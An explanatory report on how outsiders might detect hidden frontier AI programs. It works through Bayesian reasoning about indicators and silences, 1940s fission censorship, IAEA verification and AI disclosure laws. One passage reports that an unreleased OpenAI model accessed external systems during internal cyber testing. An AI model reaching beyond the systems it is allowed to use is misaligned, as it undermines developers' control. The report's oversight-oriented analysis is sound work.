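# Public signs of a hidden frontier AI program: official registers, system cards, research papers, leaderboards and code repositories

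## What a hidden AI program is and how a missing signal can count as evidence

A hidden AI program is ongoing work on a frontier model whose existence or true capability the developer keeps from the public, and sometimes from governments. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest reached at a given time. The best-known developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though a state could also run a program. Outsiders cannot look inside the data centers, so they look for evidence in official filings, company safety documents, research papers, product launches and public code activity. A missing signal can also be evidence, such as when a model that should have appeared by now has not.

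The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and test their most advanced models, and least of all about systems that companies use only in-house. An observable fact is an indicator of a hidden program if it is more likely when such a program exists than when none does. The absence of an expected signal can be an indicator in the same way. This definition is easy to meet. Most indicators also appear when nobody is hiding anything, and the hard part is judging how strongly each one points to a hidden program.

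### Four situations

The word "hidden" covers four situations, and they leave different traces.

In the mildest case, a developer announces a model but does not release it. Anthropic did this in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company gave a small number of partners access for defensive work and published a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic noted in the card that it had never before published one without putting the model on general sale. OpenAI had done something similar in 2025 with an experimental model that reached gold-medal level at a leading mathematics competition. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) pointed out that the public would not get that model for months. Outsiders know that such a model exists, but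 they cannot check how strong it is or what the company does with it.

An undisclosed model in internal deployment is harder to see. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the staff or systems of the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves out models that customers can use but that also do sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data. The disagreement matters for detection because a public model can have hidden capabilities. A company may run the model in-house with fewer safeguards and far more computing power per task, and the extra computing power can lift performance well above what customers see.

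Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, say that a public release leads to user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Internal use, they argue, leads to none of these, and information leaves the company only when the company chooses. They are right that internal use avoids this market scrutiny, but the second claim is a little too strong, because incidents and staff can also reveal information. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its research systems after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Staff also talk, as in Mills's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. But an outsider cannot count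 on an accident or a worried employee to reveal a program at any particular time.

A company can also keep governments uninformed without breaking any law. The US executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of powerful models, but the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) points out that the access and testing framework covers only models that a developer plans to release to outsiders. The institute, a think tank that wants this gap closed, adds that the US government has no visibility into some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Safe Superintelligence has never released a model, which is explained by its stated plan to have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer from this plan that the company will very likely keep every earlier system internal.

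State law goes somewhat further. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper note that these summaries are confidential and need not contain the underlying test data, and that the law provides no independent way to verify them. A company could comply and still tell officials little. Because the summaries are confidential, a member of the public who finds nothing published about a model cannot tell whether the regulator knows of it.

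The last situation is a state program run in secret. Proposals for a national program have been public. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally as capable as people. This is weak evidence of a secret program, since commissions recommend many things that never happen. An actual program would not have to publish a system card and could exempt itself from filings. If the state took over an existing company midway, the clearest sign might be that the company suddenly went quiet.

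| Situation | Public traces it could leave | Who may know more than the public |
|---|---|---|
| Announced but not released | System card, test results, statements by partners | Partners, government testers |
| Undisclosed, in internal deployment | Incidents, software leaks, staff remarks | Regulators with confidential summaries, rival states |
| Company program that governments do not know of | Gaps in filings, whistleblowers, spending too large for the known products | Suppliers, rival states |
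| Secret state program | Budget lines, construction, researchers who drop out of public life | Rival states |

The public, regulators and rival states have access to different evidence. The public includes forecasters such as FutureSearch, which in autumn 2026 treated rumors and leaks from OpenAI's programming interface as signs that a GPT-6.2-class model was imminent. Regulators can see what the law entitles them to see. Rival states have spies, and AI Frontiers argues that a state wanting to reach the leading edge would have to steal a model while it is still internal, months before release. How much spies know is unclear. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, covers what intelligence officers should do about frontier AI but makes few claims about what they are doing.

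Companies also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since rival states may try to steal their models. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, criticizes laboratories that develop models in secret and announce them only at release in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). But it concedes in a footnote that hiding a model's existence or capabilities gives some protection against theft. A developer may keep a model secret mainly because a public announcement would also inform potential thieves.

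### From training to release

Ordinary models are also out of public view for a time. Developers first collect and clean the data, then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers make the model usable by alternating between further training and tests until it meets their specifications. They add filters, tools and an interface, and deploy the system internally, externally or both.

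These steps overlap, so a model has no single completion date, and two different dates for when it was "ready" can both be correct. Anthropic, for example, takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training and also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards.

The Mythos Preview card traces a model's path from training to limited release unusually clearly. Early results in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026. Outside groups, including government organizations, tested the model for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic decided to release it only to selected partners. The public learned of it at least six weeks after internal use began. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6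 Astra model has since mentioned a comparable gate, an alignment evaluation that tests whether the model behaves as intended and can block internal use.

Developers wait to release a model for several ordinary reasons. According to the America First Policy Institute, engineers need weeks to teach it to refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure that makes it cheap enough to run, and improve it on important tasks. Customers then try it, and Fortune (2025) reported that selected test customers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for "several weeks" before its launch in December 2025. A developer may also release a model in stages. OpenAI first limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

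Longer delays before release have also been innocent. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. It had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and said it spent that time on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement. Anthropic says it trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, including "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

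A gap of a few months between training and release is therefore almost no evidence of a hidden program by itself. The America First Policy Institute calls undisclosed models universal in the industry. A claim worth testing is narrower, for instance that a particular developer has for more than a year had a model far stronger than any it has acknowledged. If "hidden program" meant any model the public had not yet heard of, every leading developer would have one most of the time and there would be nothing to detect.

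### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule states how far an observation should move an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the observation and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if a hidden program exists, divided by its probability if none exists.

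In an example with invented numbers, an observer gives a 5% probability that a developer runs a hidden program, then finds an indicator that appears in 60% of hidden programs and 40% of open ones. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, which raises the odds from 1:19 to 1.5:19. The indicator is genuine evidence, but it raises the probability only from 5% to about 7%.

If the indicator instead appears in only 5% of open programs, the likelihood ratio becomes 60/5, or 12, the odds become 12 to 19, and the probability rises to about 39%. The indicator still appears in the same share of hidden programs, so the whole gain comes from fewer false alarms, meaning cases in which the indicator appears although nobody is hiding anything. Among 1,000 developers like this one, 50 run hidden programs, and 30 of those show the indicator. About 48 of the 950 open developers also show it. So even with this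 much better indicator, most of the developers that show it have no hidden program.

The rule requires a prior probability, which no amount of evidence can supply. Halpern and O'Neill, in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, illustrate this with a coin that is either fair or has two heads. A thousand heads in a row favor the two-headed coin by a factor of 2^1000. But if the prior probability that the coin has two heads is α, the posterior is α / (α + (1 − α)/2^1000), which cannot be calculated without a value for α.

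The prior for hidden AI programs comes mostly from arguments about incentives. Stix and colleagues expect companies to find it increasingly profitable to keep their best systems to themselves, because a model that can do AI research is worth more to a company when rivals can't use it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interview participants who clearly addressed the matter, ten expected laboratories to keep such models internal and four expected public release. These are forecasts from a small sample, so they show little more than that some researchers take the idea seriously.

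People in the same interviews also mentioned pressures that work against secrecy, including commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post on whether a company could hide very fast progress made by AI systems doing AI research, considers it at least plausible that companies would try. It also lists common objections: training a powerful model might require contact with many customers, foreign intelligence services would probably find out, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. These objections are strongest against a large program that lasts for years and weak against a small team that needs four more months.

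### When silence counts

A missing signal can raise or lower the estimate. It lowers the estimate when the signal is a trace that a hidden program would leave. In the first version of the example, the indicator is missing in 40% of hidden programs and 60% of open ones, so the ratio for its absence is 40/60 and the estimate falls from 5% to about 3.4%. With the better indicator, it would fall to about 2.2%.

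A lack of releases raises the estimated probability of a hidden program when an open developer would probably have released something. Suppose, again for illustration, that 90% of open developers in a certain position would release a new model within a year, against 50% of those with a hidden program. A year without a release is then five times as likely with a hidden program (50% against 10%), which raises a 5% prior to about 21%. For Safe Superintelligence, the same year without a release is almost no evidence, because the company said at the outset that it would release nothing until the end, whether its model in the meantime was brilliant, mediocre or nonexistent.

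The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is true only when nobody had reason to expect evidence. If an indicator appears in 2% of hidden programs and 1% of open ones, failing to see it lowers the estimated chance that a program is hidden only from 5% to 4.95%. Finding such silence reassuring is a mistake. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, describes this mistake in organizations that look for spies among their own staff. The best spies may never be discovered, and organizations that treat a lack of discoveries as a sign of safety systematically underestimate the problem.

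A change in how much a developer publishes is usually stronger evidence than the amount itself. Some developers publish little because they are small, young or run by founders who dislike publicity, whether or not they have anything to hide. Comparing a developer with its own past controls for these traits. Its past rate of publication also shows how often a silent month would occur by chance. A developer that publishes two items a month on average, at random times, will have an empty month about one time in seven. At ten items a month, this happens about once in 22,000 months, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

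The change may still have an innocent cause, and it may have happened across the whole industry. Restricting a major model's release to selected partners would have looked odd in 2024. By mid-2026, the America First Policy Institute described early access for trusted defenders as a new industry norm. A restricted release now has a much smaller likelihood ratio, because developers that are open about their programs do it too. Checking whether rivals changed at the same time is an easy way to detect an industry-wide shift.

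Ignoring dependence between indicators causes worse errors. Two indicators are independent if, among hidden programs and separately among open ones, the presence of one doesn't change the chance of the other. Their likelihood ratios can then be multiplied, so two indicators with a ratio of 12 each would give 144 and raise a 5% prior to about 88%. If both instead result from one decision, so that the second appears whenever the first does, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at the 39% given by the first alone. Most real pairs lie between these cases, so the second indicator's ratio should be calculated only among programs that show the first. If the second appears in 90% of those that are hidden and 60% of those that are open, its ratio is only 1.5, and the two indicators together raise the probability to about 49%.

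After its August 2026 incident, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI explained why, but if it hadn't, an outsider who learned of both changes might have counted them as two signs of a hidden program, even though one accident caused both.

All of this assumes that the developer is not trying to fool anyone. A developer that knows the indicators can imitate normality by continuing to publish minor papers, keeping its public code busy and launching products on the usual schedule. According to Halpern and O'Neill, an observer gets no evidence about a hidden choice if every sequence of observations is equally probable whatever the choice was. In the example, if a developer with a hidden program cuts its chance of showing the indicator from 60%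 to 5%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the observer's estimate stays at 5% whether the indicator appears or not. If only half of hidden programs manage this, the ratio falls from 12 to 6.5, and seeing the indicator raises the estimate to about 25% instead of 39%.

Some of this camouflage requires no intent to deceive. A participant in the interviews on automated AI research expected companies to train a large base model, keep it, and use it to teach the cheaper models they sell. This step, called distillation, makes commercial sense on its own. Customers would see a steady run of new products while the strongest model stayed inside the company.

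Developers can also create false alarms, if only for publicity. The day before GPT-5.2 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic. "Garlic" was reportedly the model's internal code name. The hint pointed to a real unreleased model, but OpenAI was about to release it to the public.

### Four questions for every indicator

An indicator is usable only if we know what triggers it, what its baseline is, which innocent explanations it has, and how long it takes to appear. A useful test case is Charnock and colleagues' proposal that companies report how much of their in-house model use runs on internal models and how much on other models. Suppose companies published these shares and the internal share rose at one of them.

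The trigger is the chain of events that leads from a hidden program to the observation. In this case, staff have a better model than the public one and move their work to it. A strong trigger makes the indicator likely when a program exists. This trigger works only for models in wide internal use, because a program confined to a dozen people would barely change the figure.

The baseline is how often the indicator appears, or how active a source is, when nobody is hiding anything. The internal share would probably rise before every launch, as staff tested the coming model, and drop once that model became public. A rise would therefore be unusual only if neither a launch nor a drop followed it.

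Innocent explanations account for the rest of the false-alarm rate, and naming them often suggests a further check. For example, Google encourages its engineers to use an internal-only coding assistant trained on the company's own data. Such a tool would permanently raise the internal share without being a secret frontier model. Asking which tasks the internal models do would help distinguish the two.

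A missing signal is weaker evidence when the signal has had little time to appear. Charnock and colleagues suggest averaging the figure over the month before publication. If it were published quarterly, like California's summaries, a change could go unseen for three months or more. Suppose the original indicator eventually appears in 60% of hidden programs and 40% of open ones, but only a tenth of those appearances come within the first month. An observer who has seen nothing after a month should lower the probability of a hidden program from 5% to 4.9%. It should fall to 3.4% only if the indicator is still missing after its full time to appear.

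## Past silences: fission research in the 1940s and later cases

In 1942 a Soviet physicist noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and concluded correctly that the United States and Britain were working on an atomic bomb. This is probably the best-known case of inferring a secret program from missing publications. It is easy to overrate, because the papers disappeared before there was much of a program to hide, and Soviet spies were already reporting on the same work.

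### How physicists stopped publishing

Scientists in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, at the end of 1938. If each split released two or more neutrons, these could split more nuclei in a chain reaction and release enormous energy. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of such a reaction about five years earlier. According to Bernstein's *Secrets*, he immediately filed a secret patent application on it.

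In spring 1939 Szilard and a few colleagues in the United States asked other groups to hold back their results on chain reactions. The plan needed everyone's cooperation, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and kept publishing, and Szilard's own measurements soon appeared in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976) that physicists' self-censorship took more than another year to become fairly complete.

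The 1940 arrangement worked better because it relied on the journals. The physicist Gregory Breit organized a committee to which American editors sent fission papers before printing them. British physicists, whose country was already at war, had objected when the *Physical Review* published a paper that summer on making a new element from uranium. Under the new system, authors could still submit their work, and the journal recorded the date, so they could still claim to have been first.

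The discoverers of plutonium submitted two letters to the *Physical Review* after their discovery in December 1940, and the journal printed them in 1946 with a note about the voluntary delay. Even then, the editor, John Tate, had little guidance on what he could publish. APS News (2024) describes a letter to Tate in which the physicist Richard Tolman conceded that much could now be disclosed but did not recommend releasing anything specific.

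### What Flerov noticed

In 1940, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak were measuring fission in uranium when they removed their neutron source and found that the instrument still registered fission, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*. They had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. The result drew no response abroad. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, notes that the *Physical Review* stopped printing papers of this kind right afterward.

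Soviet fission research stalled after the German invasion of June 1941, and Flerov trained as an air force engineer. In 1942 he saw some recent foreign journals. According to an anniversary article in Scientific Russia, he found that they no longer carried articles on nuclear topics and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon. He wrote to his former superior, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin.

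Flerov was struck by the loss of papers on one subject, fission. Western physicists might have left it for more urgent war work, as he had, but a general move to war work should have reduced the number of papers in every branch of physics. He also knew how promising fission was, so he had good reason to doubt that everyone had lost interest.

The same inference would have been much weaker a year or so earlier. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes that the American bomb effort was only getting under way in late summer 1941, and that in April 1941 the Americans had built no reactors and enriched no uranium (Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*). By that April, the censorship had been in force for most of a year. The missing papers reflected physicists' fear of helping Germany, and an observer who took them as proof of a large American bomb project would have been wrong. The journals looked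 the same when Flerov wrote to Stalin, but by then the project was growing fast.

The missing papers also could not show how far the work had got. In *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin says that secrecy may have hidden important details but revealed the most important fact, that fission looked worth pursuing even in wartime.

Sources disagree about how much Flerov's letter mattered. Bellovin says the missing papers were arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to go ahead, and that Stalin took the point very seriously. The Nuclear Museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

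Stalin also had other sources. Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, a post on a blog about intelligence history, says that Moscow sent its agents a questionnaire on atomic weapons in summer 1941. John Cairncross, who worked for a British minister, then began supplying copies of secret documents. Soviet scientists had also lobbied for a weapon before Flerov did. Victor Maslov's *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) drew on recent research papers, most of them from abroad. Maslov made his appeal despite strong criticism from leading Moscow scientists, whom the open papers had not persuaded.

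According to a Wilson Center summary, Stalin began a small program in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by both his own scientists and intelligence reports. Scientific Russia similarly reports that Flerov was recalled from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the historian David Holloway describes a bitter Russian dispute over whether scientists or spies deserve the credit for the Soviet bomb. That dispute is a reason for caution about any account that treats one letter as decisive.

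My reading of this record would be too generous if it gave the letter more than a supporting role.

Stalin's government could read copies of British documents, so it learned little new from the absence of published papers. Flerov learned far more from that absence because he had no access to the spies' reports. Like him, most people who study AI companies from outside have no access to secret information.

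### German physicists in their usual places

The Allies applied the opposite inference to Germany, reasoning that a crash program would pull physicists out of their universities and their papers out of the journals, so normal teaching and publication were evidence against one.

During the war, Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist working on the British bomb project, checked university lecture lists for signs of a German crash program. According to his memoirs, a German physics journal still printed the lists each term. He compared them with earlier lists, found most physicists in their usual places teaching their usual subjects, and concluded that Germany had no crash program. He was right, though he wrote this account decades later, when the outcome was known.

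American scientists misread similar evidence. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, describes how they read German journals smuggled out through neutral countries. The journals contained articles by prominent scientists on atomic physics and isotope separation, which American censorship would have blocked. The Americans decided that the Nazi government was allowing these articles to trick them. Houghton's source is the memoir of Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist who later took part in the search for the German program.

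The Americans also misread the lack of intelligence. Much had leaked out about German rockets and very little about uranium, and Houghton says they took the difference as a sign of exceptional secrecy. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, reported that "almost no real information is available" on German progress, but he still thought Germany might be six months to a year ahead. In 1944 American intelligence found that the German program was far behind.

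Suspecting a trick was reasonable, but that suspicion did not make the articles evidence of a bomb project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a German crash program has a 50% chance of existing, and that lecture lists and journals would look normal in 80% of cases without a program and 20% of cases with one. Finding them normal then lowers the probability of a program from 50% to 20%. Now suppose that half of all crash programs would fake normality perfectly, while the rest would still look normal 20% of the time. The chance of normal lists and journals given a program rises to 60%, and the probability of a program falls only to 43%. Possible deception weakens the evidence, but normal lists and journals would raise the probability only if they were more likely with a secret program than without one.

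Germany did have some secret fission research. Weart's references include a captured report from January 1941 on how graphite absorbs neutrons. Normal journals and lecture lists were good evidence that Germany had no huge project needing most of its nuclear physicists, but they were a poor guide to whether a few small groups were working in secret.

The American bomb program, the Manhattan Project, later made such checks more systematic. Its scientific chief, J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave the intelligence officer Robert Furman a watch list of leading German physicists and chemists, reasoning that a German bomb program would struggle without them. Other physicists told Furman to read German journals in electronics and chemical engineering too, since a bomb would require work in both fields.

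### The censor's dilemma

Censoring all discussion of a subject hides the details but draws attention to the subject. Wellerstein describes a July 1941 article by John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, as one of many to remark that American scientists had stopped talking about fission.

Official press censorship came later and made the problem worse, because the censors had to tell the press which subject was sensitive in order to keep it out of print. On June 28, 1943, Byron Price, the director of the US Office of Censorship, asked editors not to mention "atomic energy, atomic fission, atomic splitting" or their equivalents, according to the Nuclear Museum. His confidential memorandum went to thousands of publications and radio stations, according to the history site Bunk.

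In March 1944 *Astounding* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a bomb made from uranium-235, the isotope that fissions most easily. Military intelligence suspected a leak. According to Boing Boing's 2008 summary of an account by the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, an officer ordered surveillance of Cartmill, partly because he lived in Manhattan Beach, California. Cartmill told investigators that most of the technical material came from Campbell's letters, according to a study by Albert Berger quoted on the site Lynceans. Wellerstein says that the investigators found nothing compromising and that the story gets few of the specifics right. For anyone using fiction or gossip to detect a secret program, "Deadline" is an example of a false alarm about a leak, even though the program was real.

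Accounts differ on what happened next. Wellerstein writes that the investigators told Campbell to stop talking about atomic bombs. The fan magazine *Scientifictionist* (1946) says Campbell convinced the army that suppressing atomic stories in *Astounding* would tip off the enemy. That version flatters Campbell, but the argument is sound, because readers were used to such stories and could easily have noticed a sudden stop. Both accounts may be partly true, since the army could have asked for restraint without insisting on a ban.

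Censors faced the same problem after the war. In 1950 the physicist Hans Bethe wrote an article on the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American*. Bernstein says that Bethe was scrupulous about secrets, but the US Atomic Energy Commission decided that an article on the subject by someone so prominent was revealing in itself, and had several thousand copies destroyed. In 1992 Russian officials recalled a journal issue containing intelligence documents with details of a bomb design. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the story of the recall has since appeared in print several times.

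### How nuclear inspectors use scientific papers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its analysts compare scientific papers and other open sources with what each country has declared. Under an Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement introduced in 1997, countries must also declare certain research that involves no nuclear material. If an institute publishes a paper on uranium processing and its country has declared no such work there, inspectors have a reason to ask questions.

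In 2004 the agency's analysts used this method to find papers by current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority that pointed to unreported work with nuclear material. Egypt acknowledged past experiments, and the agency treated them as failures to report rather than as a weapons program. The analysts relied on openly published papers, whereas Flerov had noticed an absence of papers.

Papers are only a small part of the system for finding undeclared nuclear sites. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the IAEA relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and its own limited information to identify suspect sites, which it then investigates. The older safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system because Iraq had come close to building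 nuclear weapons despite inspections.

Baker finds no known major failures under the stricter agreements. This is encouraging, though an undiscovered program would not be counted. The record also cannot show how much it helped to read papers, because inspectors also used satellites, site visits and tips from spies.

### An AI institute that stopped publishing

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of highly capable AI, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that most results would stay internal unless the institute explicitly decided to release them. MIRI worried that publication could speed up progress toward an uncontrolled superintelligent machine. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first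 prominent AI research organization to stop publishing all of its findings.

When MIRI suddenly stopped publishing, it was a small research group with no frontier model and without the computing resources to train one. Someone counting papers might still have seen a parallel with 1942, since MIRI also believed in the enormous power of a coming technology. At the end of 2020, it reported that its secret line of research had largely failed.

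MIRI's policy looks more like the physicists' decision of 1940 than like the Manhattan Project. In both cases, researchers without a large program of their own withheld results because they feared what others would do with them. In the physicists' case, the American government later built such a program. A publication ban motivated by safety therefore shows that researchers expect their field to become dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that they have a working system, because researchers without one also impose such bans.

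The announcement also made the silence much less surprising. OpenAI had similarly said in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. As with Safe Superintelligence, silence that an organization has announced in advance is weak evidence of a hidden model.

### Would Flerov's inference work for AI?

Only a few groups worked on fission in 1939 and 1940, so a specialist like Flerov could follow them all. AI research is far too large for that, and a hundred people could stop publishing without visibly changing the total number of papers. But few companies can train a frontier model, so an observer can follow only those.

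Fission papers had also appeared steadily enough for their absence to stand out, whereas AI companies publish unevenly and already hold back much of their work. If a company averages six papers a year on a topic, published at random times, it will go three months without one about 22% of the time. An observer who follows 40 such topics will find about nine with no papers in any quarter by chance, and can easily mistake the most suspicious-looking gap for a sign of secrecy. Flerov avoided this problem because he was looking at his own subject.

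The missing papers were easier to interpret because their likely authors were well known. Campbell's 1941 article named Harold Urey and Ernest Lawrence as scientists trying to harness atomic power. Both were, but Wellerstein thinks this was a good guess, since Urey was known for separating isotopes and Lawrence for particle accelerators. AI has well-known researchers too, but they often change employers, and one who joins a more secretive company may stop publishing for that reason alone. It would be a stronger sign if several specialists in one subject stopped publishing at the same time without changing employers.

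Flerov's biggest help may have been that fission was a recent breakthrough with urgent questions still open. It was hard to believe that every leading group had lost interest in them. Some AI breakthroughs also have obvious next steps, so a company that publishes a striking method and then nothing more about it deserves attention. But the method may have failed at larger scale, or the next step may have been a bigger training run that the company saw no reason to describe.

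Flerov could also infer more from silence because university physicists built their careers on publishing and had little ordinary reason to stop. An AI company can lose money by telling competitors what it has learned, so many companies with no hidden program would also go quiet. The same silence is therefore much weaker evidence of a hidden program at an AI company than it was among the physicists.

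## Official registers, licences and mandatory notices

An AI company can stop publishing research for commercial reasons, but those reasons don't excuse it from filings required by law. If a company must tell the state about every new model, a missing filing means that there is no new model, that the law does not cover it, or that the company is breaking the law. Official records could therefore be better evidence than journals. But most of these laws apply when a company offers a model to other people, and a hidden program can run for a long time before then.

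### What triggers a filing

China comes closest to a licensing system. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes almost any general chatbot, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under the algorithm filing rules, companies may file up to ten working days after launch, but they usually wait for approval before launching. The regulator publishes the approved services, which numbered 302 at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later.

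The Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore run a very strong model in-house, or sell access only abroad, without registering it. A new entry is good evidence that a product has just launched or soon will, but a missing entry is almost no evidence about internal models. The register also has no compute threshold, so most entries are for minor services.

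The European Union's AI Act requires earlier notice, at least on paper. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or the provider learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets before a big run, so the notice could be due before training ends. In its guidelines on these rules, the European Commission (2025) treats a model's life cycle as starting with its large pre-training run.

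But the duty falls on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who puts the model on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, models used only for scientific research, and systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Its preamble says the rules should not apply to a company's own model used in "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model only for its own research could argue that it owes no notice, but it might have trouble meeting these conditions if it uses the model to write training data for one it sells.

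The notice is confidential, but the Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. An unfamiliar name on that list would be strong public evidence that a model exists. If no such name appears, that is much weaker evidence that there is no hidden model, because a provider may persuade the Commission that its model is harmless despite its size.

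Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has also been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers may matter more than the list, since an official who suspects a hidden program can ask the developer about it directly.

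*California SB 53* (2025) sets separate duties for releases, internal use and accidents. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys such a model. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, so testers can work with it for months before the report is due.

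Only a "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow "another reasonable schedule". Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries.

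California's rules could miss a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which has no product and so presumably has revenue far below $500 million. It could train a model well above the threshold without having to report anything to the state until it released the model or had a serious accident.

SB 53 creates two small public traces before a release. A large developer must publish a safety framework once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, and it must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. A company preparing for heavy internal use of a stronger model might have to change its framework first. Companies also revise these documents after accidents, new laws and complaints, so a revision is only a reason to read the new text closely. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it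 removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, which can show outsiders where information is missing.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which moved closer to California's law, on March 27, 2026. Its main addition is a register of developers, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a large developer to identify its owners and name three contacts. The filing concerns the company, so a new model does not require a new filing.

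The registered companies also share the cost of running the responsible office, which gives each a small financial reason to complain about a rival that has not registered.

According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), developers must also publish reports on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Outsiders cannot obtain the incident reports under the state's public records law.

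Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as a mixture of transparency rules, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It differs from them in requiring an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor checking whether a company follows its own framework would have reason to ask about internal models if the framework covers them. Audits could therefore be more useful than any filing, although the first is more than a year away.

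| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Is the filing public? | Does it cover a model in internal use only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | Service for the mainland public | Before launch, in practice | Yes, as a list of approved services | No |
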